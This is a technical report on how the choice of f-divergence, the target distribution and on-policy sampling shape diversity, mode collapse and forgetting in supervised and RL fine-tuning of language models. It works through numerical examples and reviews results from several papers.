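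The theorem requires the reference to give every response nonzero probability, and f′ to be invertible and undefined at t = 0. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon qualify. Total variation fails because its derivative takes only two values. Chi-squared fails because its derivative is finite at zero, so the optimum can give a response zero probability. In the three-response example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and only A and B earn the reward of 1. With a chi-squared penalty, C's probability becomes exactly zero once β falls to 0.45, and it no longer determines C's reward. Adding t log t to the chi-squared generator fixes this, and later work uses that mixture to counter reward overoptimization.

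### What a different penalty does to the target

Solving the optimality condition for the policy gives

π(y) = π₀(y) (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state the optimum in this form, with λ inside the inverse. For reverse KL the inverse is an exponential, so λ comes out as the factor 1/Z and the result is the reward-tilted policy. Wang and colleagues at first print a version with 1/Z outside for every f, which is wrong in general, though their theorem has the correct form.

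With a forward-KL penalty, the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is β/(λ − r(y)) instead of an exponential. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.644, 0.322 and 0.034, compared with 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015 under reverse KL. If the reward for A and B were 10 instead of 1, C would keep a probability of 0.0048 under forward KL but only about 2 in 10 billion under reverse KL. A forward-KL penalty thus helps preserve the probability of responses that the reference produces, even when their reward is poor.

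A is still exactly twice as probable as B, as it would be under any penalty that satisfies the theorem. The penalty changes how fast probability falls as reward decreases. Reverse KL's mode-seeking tendency arises when a restricted model is fitted to a fixed target, though Wang and colleagues use it, and the resulting loss of variety, to motivate their work.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human comparisons of assistant responses. Higher entropy indicates more varied outputs, as does lower self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between them.

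| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Forward KL produced more varied text, but accuracy was nearly 13 points lower. However, the same β does not restrain the model equally under each penalty, so the forward-KL model may simply have learned less from the comparisons. To show that forward KL gives a better balance of variety and accuracy, an experiment would have to vary β for each penalty and compare variety at equal accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tried forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties inside the reward of the RL algorithm PPO, the penalties took such a wide range of values that training became unstable.

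Wu and colleagues give the first guarantees for f-divergence penalties in online RLHF, where the learner collects new comparisons during training. Their first algorithm favours responses whose reward is still uncertain. Its regret, the total shortfall in penalised reward over T rounds, grows no faster than log T for every f that meets the conditions above. The constant in this bound depends on f and reflects how strongly an error in the estimated reward changes a response's probability. It is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for the chi-squared mixture and at least 1 for forward KL.

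In simulations with ten possible actions and no language model, the chi-squared mixture also had a smaller shortfall than reverse KL. But each shortfall is measured against an objective with its own penalty, so a smaller shortfall does not mean a better policy by a common standard.

### DPO with one divergence in each place

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss by fitting the model to a target distribution. For each response y, let g(y) be β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], the reward that the model implies. The model then gives the preferred response w a probability σ(g(w) − g(l)) of beating the rejected response l. The target probability is 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that allows for doubt about the label. The f-PO loss is the f-divergence between these two distributions over which response wins. When f is −log t and ε goes to zero, the loss becomes −log σ(g(w) − g(l)), which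 is the DPO loss. When f is t log t, it becomes the loss of EXO, another preference method. EXO needs a positive ε because the divergence would otherwise be infinite whenever the model gave the rejected response any chance of winning.

Han and colleagues call −log t "reverse KL" and say that DPO minimises it. Their ratio t is model over target, so in this report's terms −log t is forward KL, and EXO is the reverse-KL method. DPO therefore combines a reverse-KL penalty, which defines its target, with a forward-KL fit to the observed preferences.

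For a single pair, every strictly convex f gives the same winning probability, 1 − ε. The choice of f matters when one set of weights has to compromise among many pairs. Han and colleagues obtained their best results with an α-divergence, an f-divergence whose adjustable parameter interpolates between the KL directions. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached a length-adjusted win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. This is evidence that the freedom to choose f can be useful, though a win rate does not measure coverage of a target.

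### Why demonstrations favour forward KL

f-DPG requires the developer to compute p(y) up to a constant for each response the model writes. This is possible with a reward-tilted policy because the reference probability and the reward are both known. With demonstrations, the developer has an answer that a person wrote but not the probability that people would write it, and so cannot compute p(y) even up to a constant.

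Forward KL avoids the problem because the demonstrators' probabilities appear only in the constant H(d), which training can ignore. These probabilities do not drop out for any other generator in the table, so those divergences need them or an estimate of them. Practitioners may usually use forward KL for supervised fine-tuning more for this reason than because they want to cover every mode.

Imitation learning, which trains agents from an expert's behaviour, can estimate the missing ratio by training a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish demonstrations from the model's outputs. An optimal discriminator trained on equal numbers of both gives response y a probability D(y) = d(y)/[d(y) + π(y)] of being a demonstration, so D(y)/[1 − D(y)] equals d(y)/π(y). A response with D(y) = 0.9 is nine times as probable among demonstrators as under the model. Training alternates between improving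 the discriminator and using its estimate to reward the model.

Sun (2024) applies this to language models in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For reverse KL, the reward to maximise is log D(y) − log[1 − D(y)], although his preliminary note prints the objective with the sign reversed. He recommends discriminator-based methods for open-ended tasks, especially with few demonstrations. The support he cites comes from robot control. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) used f-divergences to investigate why such methods beat supervised imitation there.

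Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that two successful imitation-learning methods, AIRL and GAIL, minimise reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence respectively, with an entropy bonus in GAIL. Supervised imitation, or behavioural cloning, minimises forward KL over the expert's actions in the situations the expert met. AIRL and GAIL differ from it both in using more mode-seeking divergences and in training the agent to visit the same situations as the expert. To separate the two effects, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which matches situations as AIRL does but minimises forward KL. They concluded from tests on simulated control problems that matching situations contributed most to the advantage of AIRL and GAIL over behavioural cloning.

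Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, place more importance on the direction of the divergence. They argue that when experts solve a task in several ways, imitating one way is often enough, and that behavior cloning and GAIL can wrongly blend them. They therefore recommend reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the supporting experiments used only grid worlds, which are small artificial mazes or maps.

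The control results may not transfer to language models. A language model's state is the text so far (the prefix), which records every earlier choice. Sun shows that, under forward KL, matching pairs of prefix and next token gives almost the ordinary supervised loss, with more weight on early tokens, and needs no discriminator. Any benefit from training on the model's own mistakes would have to come from the source of the samples.

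### How much the choice can matter

Near the target, members of the family with a smooth generator are almost interchangeable. Expanding f around t = 1 gives

D_f(π ‖ p) ≈ ½ f″(1) Σ [π(y) − p(y)]²/p(y),

which is the chi-squared divergence times a constant. The second derivative f″(1) is 1 for both KL directions and ½ for Jensen–Shannon. In the earlier example of a model at 0.55 and 0.45, Jensen–Shannon is therefore about 0.0025, half the value of either KL. The near-agreement that Mu and colleagues proved for the two KLs therefore extends to the rest of the smooth family, apart from a scale factor that a different learning rate could absorb. Total variation is the exception in the table, because its generator has a corner at t = 1.

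Different penalties produce similar policies when the policy stays near the reference. With β = 5 in the three-response example, response C gets probability 0.083 under a reverse-KL penalty and 0.085 under a forward-KL penalty. With β = 0.5, it gets 0.015 and 0.034. The choice of divergence can matter a great deal for responses whose probability is far from the target's or the reference's, but only experiments can show how common such responses are in a trained model.

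Khalifa's method minimizes forward KL using the model's own samples, and the unification extends this approach to all f-divergences. This does not prove that the direction of the KL divergence explains the difference between supervised and RL models, because the choice of divergence does not determine the target, and supervised and RL fine-tuning usually have different targets.

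## The case that the target distribution explains the differences

Penalised RL could produce a narrow model even if training fitted its target perfectly, because the target itself may be narrow. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the target is narrow under common settings. They accept that the direction of the KL matters when a single bell curve has to fit a target with two peaks. But when they replaced the bell curve with a table holding a separate probability for each outcome, both directions recovered both peaks. They consider large pretrained models flexible, like the table, so they study the best possible policy rather than the direction of the fit.

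The same reasoning can explain the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Demonstrations by many people reflect the variety among those people, while the reward-tilted policy has only the variety in the reference policy that the reward did not remove. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that minimising the forward KL to the reward-tilted policy amounts to supervised training on samples from it. If the target determines how varied the model's outputs are, that training should produce a model as narrow as RL does.

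### The odds between two responses

Under the reward-tilted policy, the log-probability of a response is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Subtracting the value for one response from the value for another removes Z:

log [πᵦ(y₁)/πᵦ(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

The log-odds at the optimum are the reference policy's log-odds plus the difference in reward, magnified by 1/β.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the better response is 2.7 times as probable under the optimal policy. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 (their paper gives 2.6 × 10⁴³). The policy would never sample the second response, although its reward is almost as high. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because the optimal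 policy's probabilities are still exponential in reward.

With verifiable rewards, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. The last term is then zero, and the odds between two correct answers stay at their reference value for every β. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as probable as another, it is still 15 times as probable at the optimum. But adding an entropy bonus of strength η to the KL penalty raises the reference odds to the power β/(β + η), so η = β would reduce odds of 15 to about 3.9.

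GX-Chen and colleagues also give an example in which both terms matter. A common response has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference policy, and a rarer one has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The optimal policy gives them equal probability when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15 the common response is 1.3 times as likely as the rarer one. At 0.10 the rarer one is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. The odds stay within three to one only for β between about 0.083 and 0.31, so a developer who wanted both responses would have to choose β carefully, and other prompts would need other values.

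Whether any of this is "collapse" depends on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference policy does. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all its high-reward responses have high probability, so a policy that gives one of them a probability of 10⁻⁴³ does not qualify. Both claims follow from the formula, and the second is more relevant to anyone who samples from the model. But GX-Chen's definition can also count a policy as collapsed when it has lost no variety. When rewards are equal, the target keeps all the variety among correct answers that the reference policy had, but adds none. A narrow target can therefore explain a loss of variety among good answers only where their rewards differ.

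### What a forward-KL penalty changes

If the developer penalises KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀), the optimum is, as before,

π(y) = β π₀(y)/[λ − r(y)],

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally good answers keep their reference odds, so a forward-KL penalty does no more than a reverse-KL penalty to even them out.

The preprint concludes that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), gives the type of KL a larger role, listing it with the reward, the reference policy and β among the factors that jointly define the target. The formula supports the abstract's wording. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses with rewards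 of 1.0 and 0.9, and β is 0.001, a forward-KL penalty gives odds of about 200 to 1. Both versions predict lopsided odds, but at 200 to 1 a few hundred samples would probably include the second response. Under reverse KL, the odds are about 10⁴³ to 1, and no feasible number of samples would include it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also think the choice of divergence matters. RL can make reasoning models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, and they argue that researchers have overlooked the choice of divergence as a remedy.

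A forward-KL penalty also restrains new behaviour much less than a reverse-KL penalty does. Suppose the reference policy produces a response with reward 1 once in a trillion samples, and all its other responses have reward 0. With β = 0.5, the reverse-KL optimum produces the rewarded response about seven times in a trillion, while the forward-KL optimum produces it half the time. The forward penalty only requires the policy to keep some probability on what the reference policy usually does.

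Training with a forward-KL penalty is still not forward-KL training. If the aim were to reduce KL(h ‖ π) for some fixed target h, raising π(y) slightly would help at a rate of h(y)/π(y). In the penalised objective, the rate is r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y). The two gradients can agree, up to a scale factor a and a constant c that normalisation cancels, only if

h(y) = [a r(y) + c] π(y) + aβ π₀(y).

The right-hand side contains π, the policy in training, unless every response has the same reward. No fixed target satisfies the equation, which is how GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient is not a forward-KL gradient. Subtracting the objective from its maximum shows what training reduces instead:

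β Σ π₀(y) [t − log t − 1], where t is π(y) divided by its value at the optimum.

This is zero only at the optimum, so it measures distance from a target, but it is neither forward nor reverse KL. The usual mode-covering and mode-seeking descriptions therefore don't automatically apply to it.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already traced a loss of variety to the target, though they had a different idea of what the target should be. On questions of opinion, where people disagree, they want the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ are exp[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]. At β = 1, the odds of y₁ over y₂ under the reward-tilted policy are therefore the reference odds multiplied by these preference odds.

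If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reference policy already favours apples 80 to 20, the optimum gives apples 90% of the time. If the reference policy gives apples only 1% of the time, the optimum gives them 2.3%, even though most people prefer them. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. A perfect reward model would not prevent it, because the distortion comes from the reference policy. They also show that smaller values of β make the distortion worse, and that other f-divergence penalties leave the reference policy in the formula for the optimum.

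Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with −log π(y), an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of one. This removes the reference term, and the target becomes exp(r(y)) divided by its sum over all responses, which matches the preference odds exactly. They prove that no other regulariser gives this match, apart from those formed by adding terms that leave the optimum unchanged.

In practice, this target was nearly useless for text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with the new regulariser, its perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities) was 2,344, against about 7 with the KL penalty, and its sentences read unnaturally. Nearly all token strings are meaningless, and without a reference policy only the reward model can rule them out. They therefore used the entropy term only for responses whose reference probability exceeded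 a threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

They measured the result by drawing two responses to each prompt and comparing the model's odds with the reward model's. The divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the reported entropy was lower than under the KL penalty in every setting they tried. In the Llama-2-7B run with the 1.57 divergence, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response length rose from 108 to 254. These entropy values look like averages per token, since they are near 1 for such long responses. If they are, the entropy of whole responses rose, mostly because the responses were longer.

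The evidence that preference collapse happens in real models is also indirect. Xiao and colleagues found that when they drew two responses to a prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because a string's probability falls exponentially with its length. But a model can express the same opinion in many strings. It can recommend tea half the time even if it does so in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability. Extreme odds between two strings therefore don't show that a minority opinion has disappeared. The same caution applies when GX-Chen and colleagues reason about single responses.

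### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the reference policy but cancel its influence among good responses. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards in each batch of samples before an otherwise ordinary RL update:

1. Set a threshold τ above which a reward counts as good. Where the range of rewards is unknown, τ can be an upper percentile of the batch.
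2. Among the good responses, choose the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Leave the reward of every response below τ unchanged.
4. Give every good response y the reward r(z) + β[log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)].

The added term makes y exactly as probable as z at the optimum. In the three-response example, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 log 2, or 1.347. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β) now gives A and B the same weight, and the target becomes 0.494, 0.494 and 0.011. At β = 0.001, raising B's reward by 0.0007 would make the two equally probable. *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, changes the target by reshaping the reference policy instead of the reward, using signals such as the model's uncertainty.

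In the test closest to ordinary use, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward. They sampled ten answers to each question in a set of creative questions and scored the answers with a different reward model. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a similar RL algorithm.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
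|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA has the highest test reward and the most varied word sequences under either penalty. It does no better than the baselines on variety of meaning, measured by the distance between sentence embeddings. The model before RL scores highest on that measure, and the reverse-KL version of MARA scores lowest. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version of MARA differs clearly from the other models on that count. The baselines also show little collapse for MARA to repair, because ordinary RL made word sequences more varied and left the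 number of distinct answers about the same. Ordinary RL did reduce variety of meaning, and MARA didn't restore it.

The molecule experiments used a language model that writes chemical structures as text, with a reward for molecules that should bind to a protein and be possible to synthesise. Each run could score 10,000 molecules. In the main results, MARA found more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, the standard RL algorithm for this task, in all four comparisons. In one, it found 6,834 to REINVENT's 6,569. MARA did not consistently produce more varied structures. At the lower reward threshold, it scored slightly worse on internal diversity in both tasks, and it found 59 well-separated structures to REINVENT's 67 in one task and 36 to 35 in the other. MARA's advantage in yield, the number of high-reward molecules found, also depended on a REINVENT setting called sigma. MARA's average yield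 was higher in all four comparisons at sigma values of 128 and 512, but lower in three of the four at 256.

### How training gets there

GX-Chen and colleagues designed the third test to expose collapse. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave any correctly formatted answer a reward of 1. They varied β and the random seed, and most runs reached nearly full reward. With ordinary rewards and a reverse-KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually 1, which it had favoured before training. With MARA, it gave both answers about equally often in many runs.

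This shows that changing the reward can preserve variety, but it is poor evidence that the original target destroyed it. Both answers earned the same reward, so at every β the target kept the model's initial odds of answering 1 rather than 2. Unless the model almost always answered 1 before training, the runs that ended on 1 overshot the target. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, but not all, so some must have ended on 2, moving away from the target in the opposite direction. The PPO model of Khalifa and colleagues that kept thanking readers had overshot its target in the same way, also under a reward that was either 1 or 0.

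A small calculation shows how training can do this. Each of the three responses in the running example has one adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward with no KL penalty. The gradient for each score is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A and B have the same reward, but A's score rises twice as fast at the start because the policy produces A twice as often. By the time C has fallen from 10% to 1%, A is about four times as probable as B. A KL penalty would eventually bring that ratio back to two, but the penalty's gradient is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001 a run could end long before that happened.

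In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the dynamics of training. They describe an irreversible contraction in which updates from rewarded samples sharpen the policy, updates from penalised samples squeeze it, and the probability of sampling valid alternatives vanishes.

Other update rules fit the target account better. Suppose each response's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. After time t, the log-odds between two responses have changed by t times their difference in reward, which gives exactly the reward-tilted policy with β = 1/t. An unpenalised run would then pass through the same policies that a penalty defines, and stopping earlier would correspond to a larger β. Equally good answers would keep their original odds relative to each other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement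 Learning* (2026) likewise finds that log-odds change linearly under idealised learning dynamics. It attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward term and treats the KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure. This fits the log-odds formula better than the title of GX-Chen's paper does, because a stronger reverse-KL penalty always reduces the effect of a reward gap.

GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mainly describes the optimum, and they present their experiments as testing whether a better optimum still helps runs that stop early. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can reduce the bias of a target but never remove it. Their argument holds for a run still approaching the target, but the runs in the "1 or 2" task had gone past it.

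MARA seems to depend on training ending before the model reaches the optimum, which gives equal probability to every string that earns a good reward. In the "1 or 2" task, the model writes reasoning before its answer. If the reward checks only the format and the answer, a string with gibberish for reasoning scores as well as a sensible one. There are far more gibberish strings, so a model at the optimum would write mostly gibberish, as OPT-1.3B did without its reference policy. MARA avoids this in practice, presumably because the model rarely samples such strings during training and so is rarely rewarded for them.

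The f-DPG runs with reverse KL produced less varied text than runs with other divergences and the same tilted target, so the target does not fully explain the differences, even where rewards differ.

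## The case that on-policy sampling explains the differences

Several research groups think supervised and RL fine-tuning produce different models mainly because RL trains on on-policy samples, which are responses the current model generates during training. Their best evidence concerns catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns a new task. RL usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, whereas the simple version of the KL-direction account predicts that it would cause more.

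The source of the samples usually changes along with the direction of the KL, but a developer can choose them separately:

| | Fixed dataset | Samples from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Supervised fine-tuning | Distributional policy gradients, with importance weights |
| Reverse KL | Offline RL, with importance weights | Policy gradient with a KL penalty |

The importance weights serve the same purpose as in Khalifa's forward-KL method. Offline RL multiplies each response's contribution by π(y)/b(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model produces response y and b(y) is the probability that the dataset's source does. A response that the model produces twice as often as the source therefore counts double. Since b(y) is unknown for demonstrations, GOLD, an offline RL method that *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) discusses, assumes that each of the N demonstrations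 has probability 1/N.

With exact importance weights, unlimited samples and a source that can produce every response, the expected gradient is the same whichever source the samples come from. The source can therefore matter only because a finite dataset carries no information about the responses missing from it, or because a method without importance weights, such as supervised fine-tuning, has a target that depends on the source.

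### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, so the reverse-KL identity doesn't apply to these runs. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. The researchers tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and older abilities such as general knowledge and coding. RL improved the new task while the older abilities stayed almost unchanged. Supervised models reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. The supervised trade-off on chemistry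 was no better at 14 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

To look for the cause, they built a toy version with a small image classifier. The network first learned to label handwritten digits and recognise items of clothing. In the digit task, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. They then trained the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forgetting followed a single curve when they plotted it against KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence from the base model to the trained one on the new task. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models.

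In the toy task, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of weight change reached at most 0.58. The distance from the base model's output therefore seems to matter much more than the direction of the KL used to measure it.

A correlation could have another cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They trained the supervised classifier on "oracle" labels, drawn from the base network's probabilities among the correct digits. That distribution is the perfectly accurate policy closest to the base network, and training on it caused less forgetting than RL did. They also trained a supervised model on responses from an RL-trained model, and the supervised model matched RL's trade-off.

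Both of these runs showed little forgetting with fixed data and forward KL, so on-policy sampling is not necessary to achieve this. It may be one way to reach a nearby target when nobody can specify that target in advance. To that extent, the sampling account is a version of the target account.

### Why policy gradient stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues use a result about rewards of 0 and 1 to explain why RL produces a small KL divergence from the original model. If responses are sampled from a model and the wrong ones are discarded, the remaining responses keep their relative proportions. Among all policies that give only correct responses, the policy with these proportions has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

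In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and A and B are correct. Filtering out incorrect answers changes the probabilities to 0.667, 0.333 and 0, which gives a KL of 0.105 from the reference. Always answering A or always answering B also earns full reward, but the KLs are 0.511 and 1.204 respectively. If every demonstrator wrote B, supervised fine-tuning would train the model toward always answering B, the farthest of the three policies from the reference. The filtered policy is also the limit of the reward-tilted policy as β goes to zero.

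They then describe RL as repeatedly filtering the current policy's samples by reward and fitting the policy to what remains. If each fit is exact and the family of models has a suitable geometry, this process converges to the correct policy nearest the starting policy. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have that geometry.

Another difficulty is that policy gradient takes only a small step towards the filtered policy before it samples again, and many small steps can lead to a different policy. In the earlier calculation, where each response had one adjustable score, A was about four times as probable as B when C had fallen to 1%. When C reaches 0.1%, the ratio is about ten, and it keeps rising without limit, so the policy approaches always choosing A. The proof allows imperfect fits if their errors add up to a finite total. Here each error is roughly C's remaining probability,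 which shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps, so the errors have no finite total.

Even so, "always A" is less than half as far from the reference as "always B". Policy gradient strengthens what the model already tends to do. This keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, though not necessarily as close as the theorem implies.

### Regenerating the data

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a total. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the supervised responses, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. In the table, the first figure is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average drop on other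 tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
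| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE is plain policy gradient, without GRPO's advantage estimate, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It often learned less than GRPO, and a model that learns little tends to forget little. But on Countdown with Qwen, it gained slightly more than supervised fine-tuning and showed no forgetting, so the advantage estimate can't be the main protection against forgetting. The KL penalty can't be either, because setting β to zero instead of 0.05 made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

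Supervised training may lower some scores by changing the format of the model's answers. After supervised training on Countdown, the Llama 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero. A rate of zero may mean that the model had started to answer every prompt as if it were a number puzzle.

Chen and colleagues next varied when the supervised training data was generated. Self-SFT, which trains on correct responses that the initial model wrote before training, caused severe forgetting. Iterative-SFT, which has the current model write new responses at the start of each epoch (a pass through the prompts), caused little or no forgetting, and its accuracy was about the same as or better than that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training on responses saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

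The failure of Self-SFT is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. Self-SFT trains on the initial model's correct responses. Shenfeld and colleagues made their oracle labels the same way, and those labels gave the best result in the toy task. The results probably differ because Self-SFT uses at most five responses per prompt, and a model trained heavily on five responses learns those responses rather than the distribution they came from.

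The KL figures support this. Suppose a model cuts its wrong answers from half of its output to 1%, without changing the relative probabilities among its right answers or among its wrong ones. Its forward KL from the initial model is then 1.61. After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama 1B had a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, so it had changed far more than filtering out wrong answers required. After GRPO on the same task, the same model had a KL of 4.1 and a drop of 0.3 points.

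Distance from the initial model predicted forgetting less well in these experiments than in Shenfeld's. The correlation between the two across models, methods and tasks was 0.52. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on MMLU moved Llama 1B further than Self-SFT did, to a KL of 48.4, but caused less forgetting, a drop of 28.9 points. The correlation may be weaker partly because it pools tasks with very different KLs, which reached the hundreds or higher for supervised training on Countdown.

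### Negative examples and vanishing updates

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that learned seven image-question tasks in sequence. On average, accuracy ended 10.4 points below its best under supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below under GRPO. On MMMU, a general benchmark, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. The comparison was uneven because supervised fine-tuning used ten times GRPO's learning rate. GRPO also learned one task, questions about pathology images, much less well, scoring 41.3% against 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning.

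Lai and colleagues agree that the KL penalty is not the main cause, although training without it became unstable and needed restarts. Their first explanation was that the reward's variance scales RL's updates and keeps them conservative. Shenfeld and colleagues took this as a claim about negative examples, the poor responses that RL makes less probable, and tested it on the chemistry task with four objectives:

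| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a preference method |
| On-policy samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the samples made the difference, and the negative examples did not.

In a later version of their paper, Lai and colleagues propose "selective updates" instead. When all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero and the prompt does not change the model. Supervised fine-tuning still pushes the model towards the demonstrated response, even if the model already answers correctly in different words.

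Shenfeld's experiment doesn't count against this newer explanation, because REINFORCE has nearly the same property. If every response gets a reward of 1, this constant drops out of the expected gradient, as constants did in f-DPG, leaving only sampling noise. The cancellation works because the samples come from the current policy, so selective updates are better understood as one reason why on-policy sampling protects a model than as a competing explanation. They also help explain why fresh data matters, because once a model has moved away from its initial policy, the gradient terms from old samples no longer cancel in this way.

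Training on fixed data need not cause severe forgetting if something else keeps the model close to its starting point. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO preserved prior knowledge when supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not. SimPO gave no protection in Shenfeld's test, possibly because its loss, unlike DPO's, does not include the reference policy. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes a similar restraint for supervised training, using an intermediate target and limiting how far it moves in KL at each iteration. Broadening the subject matter of the training data seems less useful, since general-purpose data had no consistent advantage over legal data in *CapTrack* (2026).

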